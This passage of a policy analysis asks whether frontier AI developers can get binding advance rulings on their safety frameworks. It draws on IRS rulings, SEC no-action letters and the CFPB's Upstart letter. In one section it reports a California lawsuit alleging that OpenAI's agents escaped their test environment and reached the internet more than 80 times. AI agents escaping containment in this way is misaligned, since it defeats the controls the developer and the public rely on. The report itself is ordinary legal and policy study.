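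Givati found that fees only partly explain why taxpayers seldom request advance rulings. The IRS charged nothing for them until 1987, and it issued only 3,920 in 1989, when the fee was still no more than $600. The fee later rose steeply, but the number of rulings stayed roughly constant from 1993 to 2006. Givati concluded that taxpayers avoid requesting rulings mainly because asking weakens their position against the IRS.

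### What a taxpayer gives up by asking

In 2007 the IRS audited about 1% of individual tax returns and 1.24% of corporate ones. Suppose a doubtful deduction saves a company $1 million but has a 50% chance of being rejected if the IRS reviews it. With a 1% chance of an audit, a company that simply claims the deduction loses $5,000 on average, ignoring interest and penalties. If the company asks first, the IRS will certainly review the deduction, and the average loss is $500,000.

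Very large companies can't rely on avoiding an audit. In 2004, the IRS audited all of them in several industries. But auditors miss things, and a request for a ruling points them to the exact issue that worries the company.

A company that asks for a ruling also gets a more expert reviewer. Lawyers at IRS headquarters write the rulings, while district staff conduct the audits and are more likely to make mistakes. A taxpayer can appeal a mistake that costs it money and keep quiet about one that saves it money, so it does better with the less expert auditor.

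Givati also thought the IRS would be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, because other taxpayers can read a ruling and demand the same treatment. This argument was probably weaker than it looked even then, because the Federal Circuit had said in 2004 that other decisions had effectively limited IBM's victory over the IRS to the facts of that case.

His last, less intuitive reason for not asking is that a taxpayer that has already acted may be more willing to fight, and the IRS knows this. In his example, a deal earns $100,000 before tax. The tax could be $20,000 or $80,000, and a court would choose the higher figure 80% of the time, so the expected tax is $68,000. The taxpayer could choose a different deal and keep $40,000 after tax.

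If the taxpayer asks and the IRS answers $80,000, the taxpayer drops the first deal, because doing it and appealing would leave only $32,000 on average. If the taxpayer has already done the deal without asking, it will appeal, because paying the $80,000 would leave only $20,000. The IRS might then accept the lower tax to avoid a court precedent on facts that favour the taxpayer. That would leave the taxpayer $80,000, twice what it would have had by asking. This only works if the IRS would give up a case it would probably win, which seems fairly unusual.

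Givati gives two reasons to ask for a ruling. First, a ruling protects the taxpayer from penalties, although someone with a reasonable reading of an unclear law rarely has to pay them anyway. Second, by asking, the taxpayer shows the IRS that they may abandon the deal. The IRS then has a reason to rule favourably if it would collect less tax from the alternative.

Givati thinks the disadvantages of requesting a ruling usually outweigh the advantages, except in transactions where a mistake would be very expensive. If a spin-off fails to qualify as tax-free, the company and its shareholders can both owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. Companies do request rulings in such cases. Givati counted 123 rulings in 2007 that dealt with either tax-free spin-offs or the dealings of private foundations, another area where mistakes are costly.

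Givati's explanation is persuasive for ordinary taxpayers, but he attributes the small number of rulings almost entirely to taxpayers choosing not to ask. The IRS also refuses to rule on many subjects, so some taxpayers probably wanted rulings and couldn't get them.

### Would a frontier developer have the same reasons?

The low chance of an audit matters much less to a frontier developer, which is best compared to the large companies that the IRS audits every year. There are few frontier developers, they publish their frameworks, and watchdogs check new releases against them. But outsiders can't see all of a developer's internal tests, so a request could still reveal a weakness that nobody would otherwise have found.

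In principle, a developer has more reason than a taxpayer to worry about penalties, because SB 53 doesn't excuse an honest misreading of a framework.

Releasing first may also help a developer in the way Givati describes. Once customers depend on a model, an Attorney General who would have advised against releasing it may hesitate to sue over it. A state that wanted developers to ask would have to make clear that releasing first doesn't improve their position.

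### What a ruling is worth to each side

Diller and Vollert's *Economic analysis of advance tax rulings* uses decision theory to find the most an investor should pay for a ruling, or for an outside consultant's help with the same question. Its main idea is that information is worth something only if it might change what the investor does.

Suppose a project earns $1 million before tax, the tax is equally likely to be $200,000 or $800,000, and the investor has an alternative that pays $400,000 after tax. Without a ruling, the project is worth $500,000 on average, so the investor chooses it. With a ruling, the investor can switch to the alternative if the tax is high, which raises the average to $600,000. The ruling is therefore worth up to $100,000. If the alternative paid only $100,000, the investor would choose the project either way, and the ruling would be worth nothing.

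*Boon or Bane?* (Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues, 2016) adds the tax authority's side. In its model, a revenue-maximising authority offers rulings if they greatly reduce its audit costs or make it more likely to detect doubtful tax issues. In special cases, its best fee is so high that no taxpayer requests a ruling. The results also hold for an authority that maximises society's wealth.

This suggests a conflict, because rulings appeal to the authority partly by exposing doubtful issues, and Givati's taxpayers want to avoid exposing them. A low fee doesn't remove this problem. Diller and colleagues say their results help explain why taxpayers facing great uncertainty often don't ask even when the fee is low.

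*How Much to Pay for Tax Certainty?* (Chen, Hieber and Sureth-Sloane, 2022) examines the value of rulings for risky investments under tax systems that let investors offset losses. All of this work is theoretical. Diller and colleagues suggested testing their predictions about investment by studying countries that change their rules on rulings.

### Fees and waiting times

The IRS now charges $43,700 for most private letter rulings, up from $10,000 in 2007. Taxpayers with gross income below $400,000 pay $3,450, and those with less than $10 million pay $9,775. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average and up to 200, though the figure includes requests for determination letters, a simpler kind of answer.

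For a large company, the wait is usually the bigger drawback. Givati reported that the IRS rarely issued a ruling in less than 90 days, and that complex or novel requests could take six months to a year. The IRS generally handles requests in the order it receives them and makes exceptions only in rare cases, such as a hostile takeover or a deadline set by a court. A closing date the company chose itself doesn't qualify, so a planned product launch presumably wouldn't either.

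The IRS has also lost many of the people who do this work. Its workforce fell from 102,113 to 75,702 between January and June 2025, and the Office of Chief Counsel, which writes the rulings, was among the units with significant losses, according to Fox Rothschild's *Taxpayer Advocate Offers Candid Assessment of State of IRS Workforce* (2025). Skadden's *A Depleted IRS May Turn to Expedited Processes* predicted that the remaining lawyers would prioritize guidance on the 2025 tax act and have less time for private rulings. They also handle enforcement and litigation, which account for more than three-quarters of Chief Counsel's new cases, according to Accounting Today.

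The effect of short staffing is clearest for multinationals' advance pricing agreements. RegFollower (2026) reported that the IRS completed 110 agreements in 2025, down from 142 the year before, while companies applied for 178. The median agreement took 41.6 months, and 622 applications were still pending. At the 2025 pace, the IRS would need more than five years to clear them, even with no new applications.

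These companies pay $121,600 for a new agreement and wait about three and a half years, so some of them must value certainty highly. Givati had argued that the reasons he gave for companies not asking also applied to pricing agreements, and that applications were unlikely to grow much. His argument may still hold for most multinationals, but the immediate problem is that the IRS can't keep up with those that do apply.

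Publicity may also deter some companies. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reported that tax directors were shying away from rulings because of newer disclosure rules, including the EU's, and looking for certainty elsewhere.

### Questions the IRS won't answer

Every year the IRS publishes a list of subjects on which it won't rule. The 2026 list has more than 150 specific entries under the strictest heading alone. International tax has a separate list, which the agency updated in January, according to Bloomberg Tax.

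Many of the entries are questions that depend on facts or on someone's state of mind, and these are often the ones a nervous taxpayer most wants answered. The IRS won't say in advance whether a worker will be an employee or an independent contractor. It won't decide whether a company wrote a contract mainly to get around a tax rule, a question it calls "inherently factual in nature". It also won't say whether a taxpayer has acted in good faith or would face a criminal penalty for a proposed transaction.

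The IRS usually won't give a "comfort" ruling on a settled question of law, though it may add one if it is already ruling on another issue in the same transaction. It also generally won't rule on a question that it can't readily resolve before it issues a regulation or other general guidance. If the answer isn't reasonably certain, it may still rule, but only when it thinks this would be best for tax administration.

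Both limits are defensible. Answering an easy question takes up a lawyer's time and tells the taxpayer little. Answering a hard question early might commit the agency to a policy it hasn't thought through. But the first requests to interpret safety commitments would mostly raise hard questions, because there are hardly any earlier decisions to follow. An authority that copied the IRS's limits could end up refusing most of the requests worth making.

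The IRS can also refuse to rule because it doesn't have the resources. It then has to treat everyone who asks about the same issue consistently, and it will consider adding it to its list of issues it won't rule on. This is fair to competitors, but it means one refusal can keep everyone from getting a ruling on that issue.

An agency can also save time by answering only part of each request, as the IRS does in its restored programme for "significant issues" in corporate deals. According to Bloomberg Tax, an IRS lawyer said in June 2026 that the agency didn't want "to go super-deep" on every potential issue but wanted the flexibility to raise an obvious concern.

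### The SEC stops checking shareholder proposals

In November 2025 the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance stopped answering most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, the kind of request that let Cracker Barrel avoid a vote on discrimination. It would still consider arguments that state law made a proposal improper. The division cited the recent government shutdown, the volume of other filings it had to review and its existing guidance. The policy covered the proxy season that ended on 30 September 2026.

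A company that wanted to leave out a proposal still had to notify the SEC. If it stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for leaving it out, the staff would reply that they did not object, relying on the company's statement without checking it.

A letter that only accepts the company's opinion takes the agency almost no work, but it is also of little use. The company doesn't learn whether it is right, and investors who disagree lose the staff's review and have to go to court. A similar letter for frontier developers could do harm, because the public might think the state had examined a safety commitment when it had only accepted the developer's opinion.

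The SEC could make this change without new legislation because no statute required its staff to answer. A developer that planned its releases around a voluntary ruling service would risk the agency changing that service in the same way.

### What asking would cost a developer

A company can weigh all this with a simple test. It should ask for a ruling when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *F* + *w* × *D* + *q* × *X*

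The left side is the expected loss the ruling removes, and the right side is the cost of asking. The values below are assumptions for a frontier developer, chosen to make asking look fairly attractive.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Share of the loss that the ruling removes | 1, meaning complete protection |
| *p* | Chance of successful enforcement without a ruling | 0.2 |
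| *L* | Loss if that happens | $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation |
| *F* | Cost of preparing the request | $123,700, from the IRS's standard fee and 80 hours of work at $1,000 an hour |
| *w* | Weeks by which asking delays the release | 10 |
| *D* | Cost of each week's delay | $7.7 million |
| *q* × *X* | Chance of extra scrutiny times its cost | Zero |

The weekly cost assumes that the developer has annualized revenue of $40 billion, roughly what press reports gave for OpenAI in August 2026, and that 1% of this depends on the new model. That 1% is $400 million a year, or about $7.7 million a week.

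The ruling is then worth at most $200,000, while a ten-week delay would cost about $77 million. Even one day's delay would cost $1.1 million, more than the maximum fine. At any plausible fee, the delay would still cost more than the ruling is worth.

The estimate of *D* is crude. It counts lost revenue rather than lost profit, and some customers would keep using an older model or buy the new one later. But a rival might release a similar model during those ten weeks and keep the customers permanently. Even if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate, the delay would cost $7.7 million.

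The test also assumes that the developer could deal with an adverse answer cheaply, for example by adding a safeguard. If the developer would have to cancel the release, asking is even less attractive, because it would also lose what the model would have earned.

### Which losses could justify the wait?

At these values, a ten-week delay would be worthwhile only if *L* were at least about $385 million, since a fifth of that is $77 million. If the ruling removed only half of the loss, *L* would have to be at least about $770 million.

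Fines could reach $385 million only if a court found hundreds of violations at SB 53's maximum penalty, or 154,000 violations at the $2,500 each that California seeks from OpenAI under other laws. A court could conceivably find 154,000 violations if it counted every affected user separately, but an advance ruling on SB 53 wouldn't cover those other laws.

The developer could more realistically lose this much if it were ordered to withdraw the model. On the same assumptions, a year off the market would cost $400 million. Losing customers who bring in 1% of revenue for a year would cost the same, which could happen if hospitals or government departments stopped trusting the developer's promises. Damages after a serious accident could be much larger, because the disasters SB 53 is meant to prevent include some that cause more than $1 billion in damage.

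But *s* is probably small for most of these losses. A favourable letter from the Attorney General might reassure customers, but it wouldn't stop a private group from seeking an injunction or an injured person from claiming damages. A ruling protects best against the state's own fines, which are too small to justify a long delay.

A developer can do much better by asking early. If it asks what "release" means while it is still training the model, and gets an answer before the model is ready, *w* is zero. With preparation costs of $123,700, asking is worthwhile whenever *L* exceeds about $620,000, so the maximum fine for one violation would be enough to justify it. But the authority would have to accept questions about models that don't exist yet, and the IRS's ban on hypothetical questions might rule some of these out.

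Even then, the developer gains little by asking. If the request takes 80 hours to prepare, the developer comes out $76,300 ahead, but a 10% chance that the request leads to an investigation costing $1 million would more than cancel this gain. A novel question might take 200 hours to prepare, which would raise the cost to $243,700, and asking would no longer be worth it.

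## What happened when a lender got a no-action letter for its AI model?

In September 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter to the online lender Upstart, covering a machine-learning model that decides who can borrow and at what interest rate. The CFPB renewed the letter in 2020, but in 2022 Upstart asked to end it early because it wanted to change the model sooner than the CFPB could review the changes. A frontier developer with a ruling on one of its models could easily face the same problem.

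### The legal doubt

Banks and other lenders use Upstart's model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. The model sets an interest rate to match and rejects anyone whose rate would exceed the lender's limit. By the time of Upstart's renewal request, the model used more than 800 variables, including education and employment history (Upstart, 2020). Under the eligibility rules in its original request, Upstart considered people with no credit score if they had a degree or were studying for one (Upstart, 2017).

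The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender that never looks at an applicant's race could still face a claim of "disparate impact" if a neutral criterion leaves one group worse off without sufficient justification. Considering an applicant's education could have this effect, because people in some racial groups are less likely to have degrees.

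Relman Colfax, a law firm that later monitored Upstart's lending, analysed disparate impact in three steps, asking whether there was a significant disparity between groups, whether the model served a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory model could meet the same need. Upstart faced difficulty because regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests like these but had not said which results would be unacceptable for an AI model.

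Unlike DoubleZero, which could tell the SEC about its payments before making them, Upstart couldn't fully describe the decisive fact in advance. Whether its model discriminated depended on the results the model produced, so the Bureau made testing a condition of the letter.

### The 2017 letter

The Bureau adopted its first policy on no-action letters in February 2016 and indicated from the start that it would not issue many, according to Cocheo's *CFPB grants first no-action letter*. In the letter to Upstart, CFPB staff (2017) wrote that they had "no present intention" to recommend action under the Act over the model Upstart had described in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. The letter was to last three years, but staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason.

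If the facts Upstart had given were materially wrong, or if it broke a condition, the letter would automatically stop applying and staff could recommend action over past conduct. Staff added that the letter did not interpret the law or bind the Bureau, and that they did not intend any court or other agency to defer to it.

The lender's letter was better than DoubleZero's in one respect, because the official who signed it was in charge of the Bureau's supervision, enforcement and fair lending work. The promise therefore came from the people most likely to recommend bringing a case.

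In return, Upstart reported to the Bureau every quarter. It had to compare its model with a hypothetical "traditional model", which used ordinary application and credit-file data and no machine learning. It tested whether its model approved more people or offered them cheaper loans, and whether it produced greater disparities between groups than the traditional model did. If the disparities were greater, Upstart had to check whether people in different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate.

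### How to read the 2019 results

Two Bureau officials published highlights from these tests in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (Ficklin and Watkins, 2019). Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and average annual rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 were approved about twice as often.

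Both headline figures are relative changes. Upstart's model approved 127 people for every 100 the traditional model would have approved. Upstart later put the fall in rates for 2018 at 3.57 percentage points. If that was the same comparison, the average rate fell from roughly 22% to 19%.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Upstart ran the simulations, and the Bureau did not replicate them. The traditional model was Upstart's own approximation of how other lenders work, so a bank with a better model might have seen a smaller gain. The results also combined the effects of machine learning and unconventional data, so we can't determine from them whether the education data, probably the most legally doubtful part, helped at all.

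The fair lending tests also found no disparities that required further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan. But the tests compared one model with another, and a new model can approve more applicants from every group and still leave a large gap between groups. For example, if the traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, a 27% increase in approvals for both groups raises the rates to about 51% and 25%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to about 25.

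Upstart announced the 27% figure on its website with the words "According to the CFPB", although Upstart had supplied the figure itself. Ficklin and Watkins had written that neither the letter nor their post endorsed the company.

### A stronger promise in 2020

The Bureau renewed the letter on 30 November 2020 under a revised policy, the CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019). In its application, Upstart had asked that staff continue to refrain from recommending action. The CFPB (2020) gave a stronger commitment, that the Bureau itself "will not make supervisory findings or bring a supervisory or enforcement action" over discrimination arising from the model. Upstart could "reasonably rely" on this for 36 months.

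The Bureau could still terminate the letter, for example if the model did not perform as expected. But it would not then penalise Upstart for past conduct unless the company had failed to comply in good faith and that failure had substantially injured consumers. The IRS gives taxpayers fairly similar protection when it revokes a private letter ruling.

In return, the Bureau also asked more of Upstart, which had to test its model regularly for accuracy and adverse effects by group, look for less discriminatory alternatives, and give the Bureau the software code it used to carry out the testing plan. Upstart also had to notify the Bureau before making significant changes to the model.

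The letter covered the model "as that model is described in the Application", but the application described a model that kept changing. Upstart had released nine major versions and many minor ones since 2014, and said more improvements were coming. It is unclear whether the Bureau had accepted one version or the process of updating it. The published conditions required Upstart to notify the Bureau of a significant change but not to get permission, and did not specify how long Upstart had to wait before going ahead.

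### The end of the letter

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables to the model. The CFPB said it needed enough time to evaluate them rigorously. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, so that it would expire on 30 May. Upstart wanted to respond promptly to changes in the credit markets and expected to make more urgent revisions, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022).

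The Bureau treated Upstart's notice as a request to end the letter and did so on 8 June, eight weeks after the notice. In its order, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the Bureau said it had "not performed the analysis necessary" to conclude whether the model violated the Act. It said that keeping the letter in place responsibly would require closer monitoring of the model, because the public might take the letter as a finding that the model was lawful. It agreed with Upstart that closer monitoring would prevent quick business decisions.

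The Bureau had therefore promised for nearly five years not to act over a model whose legality it had never determined. This was consistent with the wording of both letters, but most people who heard that a regulator had cleared an AI model would expect the regulator to have found it legal.

Delay could have hurt borrowers too. Upstart reported that its model approved 27% more borrowers than the traditional model in 2018 and 44% more in 2019. If the updates were as good as this suggests, people would have missed out on loans while the Bureau reviewed the updates. But the Bureau wanted to review them first because an update could also have made the model more discriminatory. According to Banking Dive, Upstart said after the letter ended that it would keep testing every update for fairness before using it.

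### The outside monitor had the same problem

Senators had written to Upstart about a report finding that lenders' use of educational data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. Several nonprofits raised similar concerns. Two of them, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF) and the Student Borrower Protection Center, reached an agreement with Upstart in December 2020 that set up an independent audit of its lending. The agreement, which LDF (2020) published, required Upstart to give the auditor the data and documents needed for the audit.

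Relman Colfax took on this work and, in its third report, identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and less discriminatory. But Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished the analysis, so recommending the alternative would not have been useful. The firm instead recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to its current model or to later updates.

The monitoring ended in an impasse over how to assess compliance with the Act. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) says that by then Relman Colfax had found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals that disadvantaged Black applicants. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 results, because a model can produce a significant disparity without doing worse than a traditional one. It also doesn't prove that Upstart broke the law, because showing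 a disparity is only the first of the three steps.

### The Bureau's policy after Upstart

The Bureau let its 2019 policy expire on 30 September 2022. It said the policy had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers and had not been transparent enough, according to ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022).

When the Bureau issued a new policy in January 2025, it explained what it thought had gone wrong with Upstart's letter. It said that other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving the letter, which outsiders apparently took as an endorsement. Upstart's shares began trading on Nasdaq about two weeks after the 2020 renewal. The letter may well have helped the company, but the timing alone doesn't show how much.

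Under the new policy, the Bureau would publish each application, take comments for 60 days and invite competitors to apply. It would not approve a letter for only one company on a given topic, and recipients couldn't advertise their letters. A frontier developer would find it hard to satisfy the rule against single-company letters, because each developer writes its own safety commitments.

A letter would end automatically if the company changed its product so much that it no longer fitted the letter's description, unless the Bureau had approved an amendment. The Bureau expected to decide on amendments within 30 days of telling the company that its request was complete.

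This is clearer than the 2020 arrangement, but it might not have kept Upstart in the programme. Nine major versions in six years is about three during the two-year life of a letter under the new policy. Upstart might have had to wait a month or more for approval of each one, and to work out which of its many minor updates also needed approval.

The Bureau withdrew the new policy on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, so companies had little time to try it. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the Bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. This is an odd reason for withdrawing a voluntary procedure that companies use to get relief. His other argument, that the Bureau was cutting back enforcement and so had less need for guidance,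 fits no-action letters better.

Vought described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the Bureau does not appear to have issued a replacement. So in late 2026 it seems to have no standing policy for granting no-action letters, although it could probably still grant them case by case.

The Bureau has also largely removed the doubt that led Upstart to ask. In April 2026 it finalised a rule under which it will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau's reading. State discrimination laws haven't changed, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's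 Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out, so a lender like Upstart still faces as much risk from the states as before.

### Which rulings would survive a new model?

The Bureau and Relman Colfax had different powers and were looking for different things, but Upstart's updates came too quickly for both of them. The problem therefore went beyond a slow government agency. Anyone collecting evidence about how a model behaves will have trouble if the company replaces the model before they finish.

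How long a ruling stays useful to a frontier developer would depend on the question it asks. A ruling on what "release" means should still apply to the next model, but a ruling that certain safeguards are adequate for a particular model could go out of date as quickly as Upstart's letter did. A procedure for frontier models would therefore need rules about updates mainly for rulings on safeguards.

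Upstart gave up about 18 months of protection so it could change its model promptly. This supports the earlier estimate that delay can easily cost a company more than a ruling is worth. But the Bureau had called its no-action programme ineffective a month before the letter ended, so Upstart may have thought it wasn't giving up much.

We can't judge from one lender's experience how well such a letter would protect a frontier developer. Upstart also asked about an act of Congress, not about its own promises, and it could check its predictions against more than nine million repayment events. A developer that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe can't learn from its mistakes in this way, so an authority would have to rely much more on tests done before anything went wrong.

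## Can a frontier developer get a binding reading in the United States today?

Upstart asked a regulator that enforced the relevant law and had a written policy for answering companies. A frontier developer would struggle to find such a regulator. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 but has no procedure for interpreting a developer's safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, has a procedure for answering companies, but its answer wouldn't settle what a framework requires under California law. A developer therefore probably can't get a binding reading of its commitment today unless it persuades a court that it already has a real dispute with the state.

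New York may offer a better route once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York agencies can issue rulings that bind the issuing agency, but it is unclear whether any agency could use that power to interpret a framework.

### What SB 53 offers instead of rulings

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue developers, the Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the act's definitions. The Legislature did not ask any of them to answer a developer's questions about its framework, and it set no form, fee or deadline for such questions.

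When the Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions, it must consider how easily companies can tell, before they start training a model, whether the act will cover them. But the department sends its recommendations to the legislature, so a company that is unsure still has to work out the answer itself.

SB 53 comes closest to a binding assurance in its rules on reporting incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare to the office that it intends to follow the federal standard. As long as it meets that standard, it counts as complying with California's reporting rules. If it falls short, it also violates California law. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office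 revokes the regulation.

This safe harbour is well designed because the developer knows whom to notify, what it must do and how the protection could end. But it covers only incident reporting, and the office can't extend it to the promises in a framework. If California wanted to offer protection for safety commitments, its drafters could start from this provision.

A developer has to rely on its own interpretation of those promises. SB 53 requires it to publish part of that interpretation, because the transparency report for a new model must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. Suppose the framework promises "enhanced monitoring" before release, and the developer explains in its report that automated checks on every account satisfied this promise. The act's good-faith exception could cover that explanation, but not the release itself. The Attorney General also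 does not accept the explanation by failing to object to it.

A developer can reduce the problem by defining its terms in the framework. SB 53 already requires it to describe there how it sets capability thresholds and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A clear definition of "release" should also carry considerable weight, since the developer's duty is to comply with the framework. Adding one is probably the most useful thing a developer can do without anyone's permission. But a definition can't prevent a dispute about whether the facts fit it, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which may not favour a narrow reading.

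SB 53 doesn't stop the Attorney General's office from writing an informal letter saying it doesn't object to a developer's plan. Such a letter would resemble an SEC no-action letter, and a later Attorney General could disagree with it. It might also become public. The act exempts incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, and employees' reports from California's public records law, but it doesn't mention questions about a framework. A developer would have to hope that a general exemption covered its letter.

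### Who can ask for a formal opinion

California's Attorney General also publishes formal legal opinions, but a company can't request one. Section 12519 of the state's Government Code limits requests to public officials, such as legislators, heads of state agencies and district attorneys.

A developer could try to persuade a legislator to ask the Attorney General for an opinion on its behalf. Courts give these opinions considerable weight, although they don't have to follow them. This might work for a question about the statute, such as whether a company "deploys" a model by giving it to customers who agree to send back test results. It would work much less well for the meaning of "enhanced monitoring" in one company's framework, because the Attorney General would have to interpret a private document, probably without knowing much about how the company's monitoring worked.

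California has a more formal procedure. Section 11465.20 of the Government Code lets a person ask a state agency for a "declaratory decision" on how a statute applies to specified circumstances. The decision is as binding as the agency's other decisions in individual cases, but the agency can refuse to give one.

This procedure covers only questions within the agency's "primary jurisdiction". The Office of Emergency Services might conceivably use the procedure to explain when a developer has "discovered" an incident, because the office receives the reports. But the Attorney General enforces the duty to follow a framework by suing in court, where a judge decides the case. It is therefore doubtful that any California agency has the required jurisdiction over frameworks.

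### The opinion clause in California's privacy law

California has already tried giving businesses a right to ask for legal guidance. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 let any business or third party seek the Attorney General's opinion on how to comply. The one-sentence clause didn't set a fee or a deadline, or specify whether a company that followed an opinion would have any protection.

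Xavier Becerra, then Attorney General, objected in an August 2018 letter to legislators that the clause gave his office an unlimited duty to provide private companies with legal advice at taxpayers' expense. He also saw a conflict of interest, because his office would be advising companies it might later have to sue for violating Californians' privacy.

In 2019 Becerra supported a bill, SB 561, that would have replaced individual opinions with general published guidance, but it failed. The clause disappeared after voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020. That measure rewrote much of the privacy law and created a separate agency to enforce it and give businesses guidance.

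Becerra's objection to the cost was strong because the law covered a huge number of businesses, any of which could have asked for free advice. It is much weaker for frontier AI because SB 53's duty to follow a framework applies only to large frontier developers. The state would get few requests and could charge enough to cover its costs.

The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. If a state lawyer wrote to a developer that its monitoring was adequate, the developer would show the letter to the judge in any later case. But many agencies both advise companies and take action against them. The IRS manages the conflict fairly well by having one group of lawyers write its rulings and other officials check the facts. California could do something similar, but the legislature would probably have to pay for staff with the necessary technical knowledge.

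### The state's case against OpenAI

In the November suit over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The suit looks like a case under SB 53 because much of it is about whether OpenAI did what it had said it would do.

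But the cover of the complaint cites only California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute. Neither the complaint's introduction nor the International Business Times UK's description of the two claims mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still matter because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was one such practice.

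The state has good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 lets the Attorney General recover a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework, but it doesn't mention a court order to change the developer's conduct. In the OpenAI case, the state wants an order requiring the company to develop and test its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

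The fines, by contrast, could be smaller than under SB 53. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI defendants would each owe at most $2,500 per violation, or $400,000 between them. The maximum under SB 53 would be $80 million. A court might count the violations differently, and many of the incidents might not have broken OpenAI's framework. But the comparison suggests that the state cares more about changing how OpenAI works than about the fines.

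The state is seeking its court order under laws that a ruling on SB 53 wouldn't cover. To protect a developer from a case like this one, the Attorney General would have to promise not to sue under any state law over the conduct the developer had described, and few officials would agree to that.

Even such a broad promise might not have helped OpenAI. If it had asked in the spring whether its testing environment was secure enough to match its public statements, it would presumably have described an environment that kept its agents off the public internet. The agents did reach the internet, so the description would have been wrong, and under the rules most agencies use, OpenAI would have lost its protection.

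The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the state is right, it has had trouble getting the facts even with subpoenas. Issuing a binding reading based on facts a developer chose to provide would then be risky for the state, unless someone at the company had to swear that the account was complete, as the IRS requires.

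### New York's declaratory rulings

New York law has a procedure that looks almost ideal. Under section 204 of the State Administrative Procedure Act, anyone can petition an agency for a declaratory ruling on how a statute it enforces applies to particular facts. The ruling binds the agency unless a court changes it or sets it aside. The agency can later change a valid ruling, but not retroactively.

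A New York agency's ruling is firmer than the IRS's promise because New York agencies have to follow a statute, while the IRS's promise depends on its own policy. A company that dislikes its ruling can also challenge it in court. The main weakness is that the agency may decline to answer.

Section 204 covers statutes and rules, not safety frameworks, but a developer could ask about its framework indirectly. Suppose it wants to give 200 outside testers access to a model before switching on the monitoring that its framework promises "before release". It could ask whether this would breach its duty under the RAISE Act to follow the framework. To answer, the agency would have to decide whether the testers' access counted as a release.

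The harder problem is finding the right agency. The RAISE Act sets up an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services, but the state's Attorney General brings the lawsuits for penalties. Under section 204, an agency can give a declaratory ruling only on a statute it enforces, so if only the Attorney General can enforce the duty to follow a framework, the department can't rule on that duty. The department might still be able to rule on matters it administers, such as what a developer has to file.

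A developer could petition the Attorney General instead, but it is unclear whether section 204 would apply to an office whose role under the act is to bring court cases. The legislature could settle this in one sentence by giving the new office the power to issue rulings that bind the Attorney General. New York would then have a much better procedure than California, at least on paper.

A New York ruling wouldn't bind officials in California, but it might influence them, because a developer will probably publish the same framework in both states. This could also work against the developer, since an unfavourable ruling would give California's lawyers an argument they might not have thought of.

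### Would an outside assessment protect the developer?

Instead of asking a public official, a developer could pay an independent expert to check whether it has kept its commitments, which would require the expert to interpret them. SB 53 encourages such checks to some extent, because a developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and disclose in its transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved. But the act gives a developer no legal protection for receiving a favorable assessment.

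State bills on outside assessment include California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and helped certified developers defend against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

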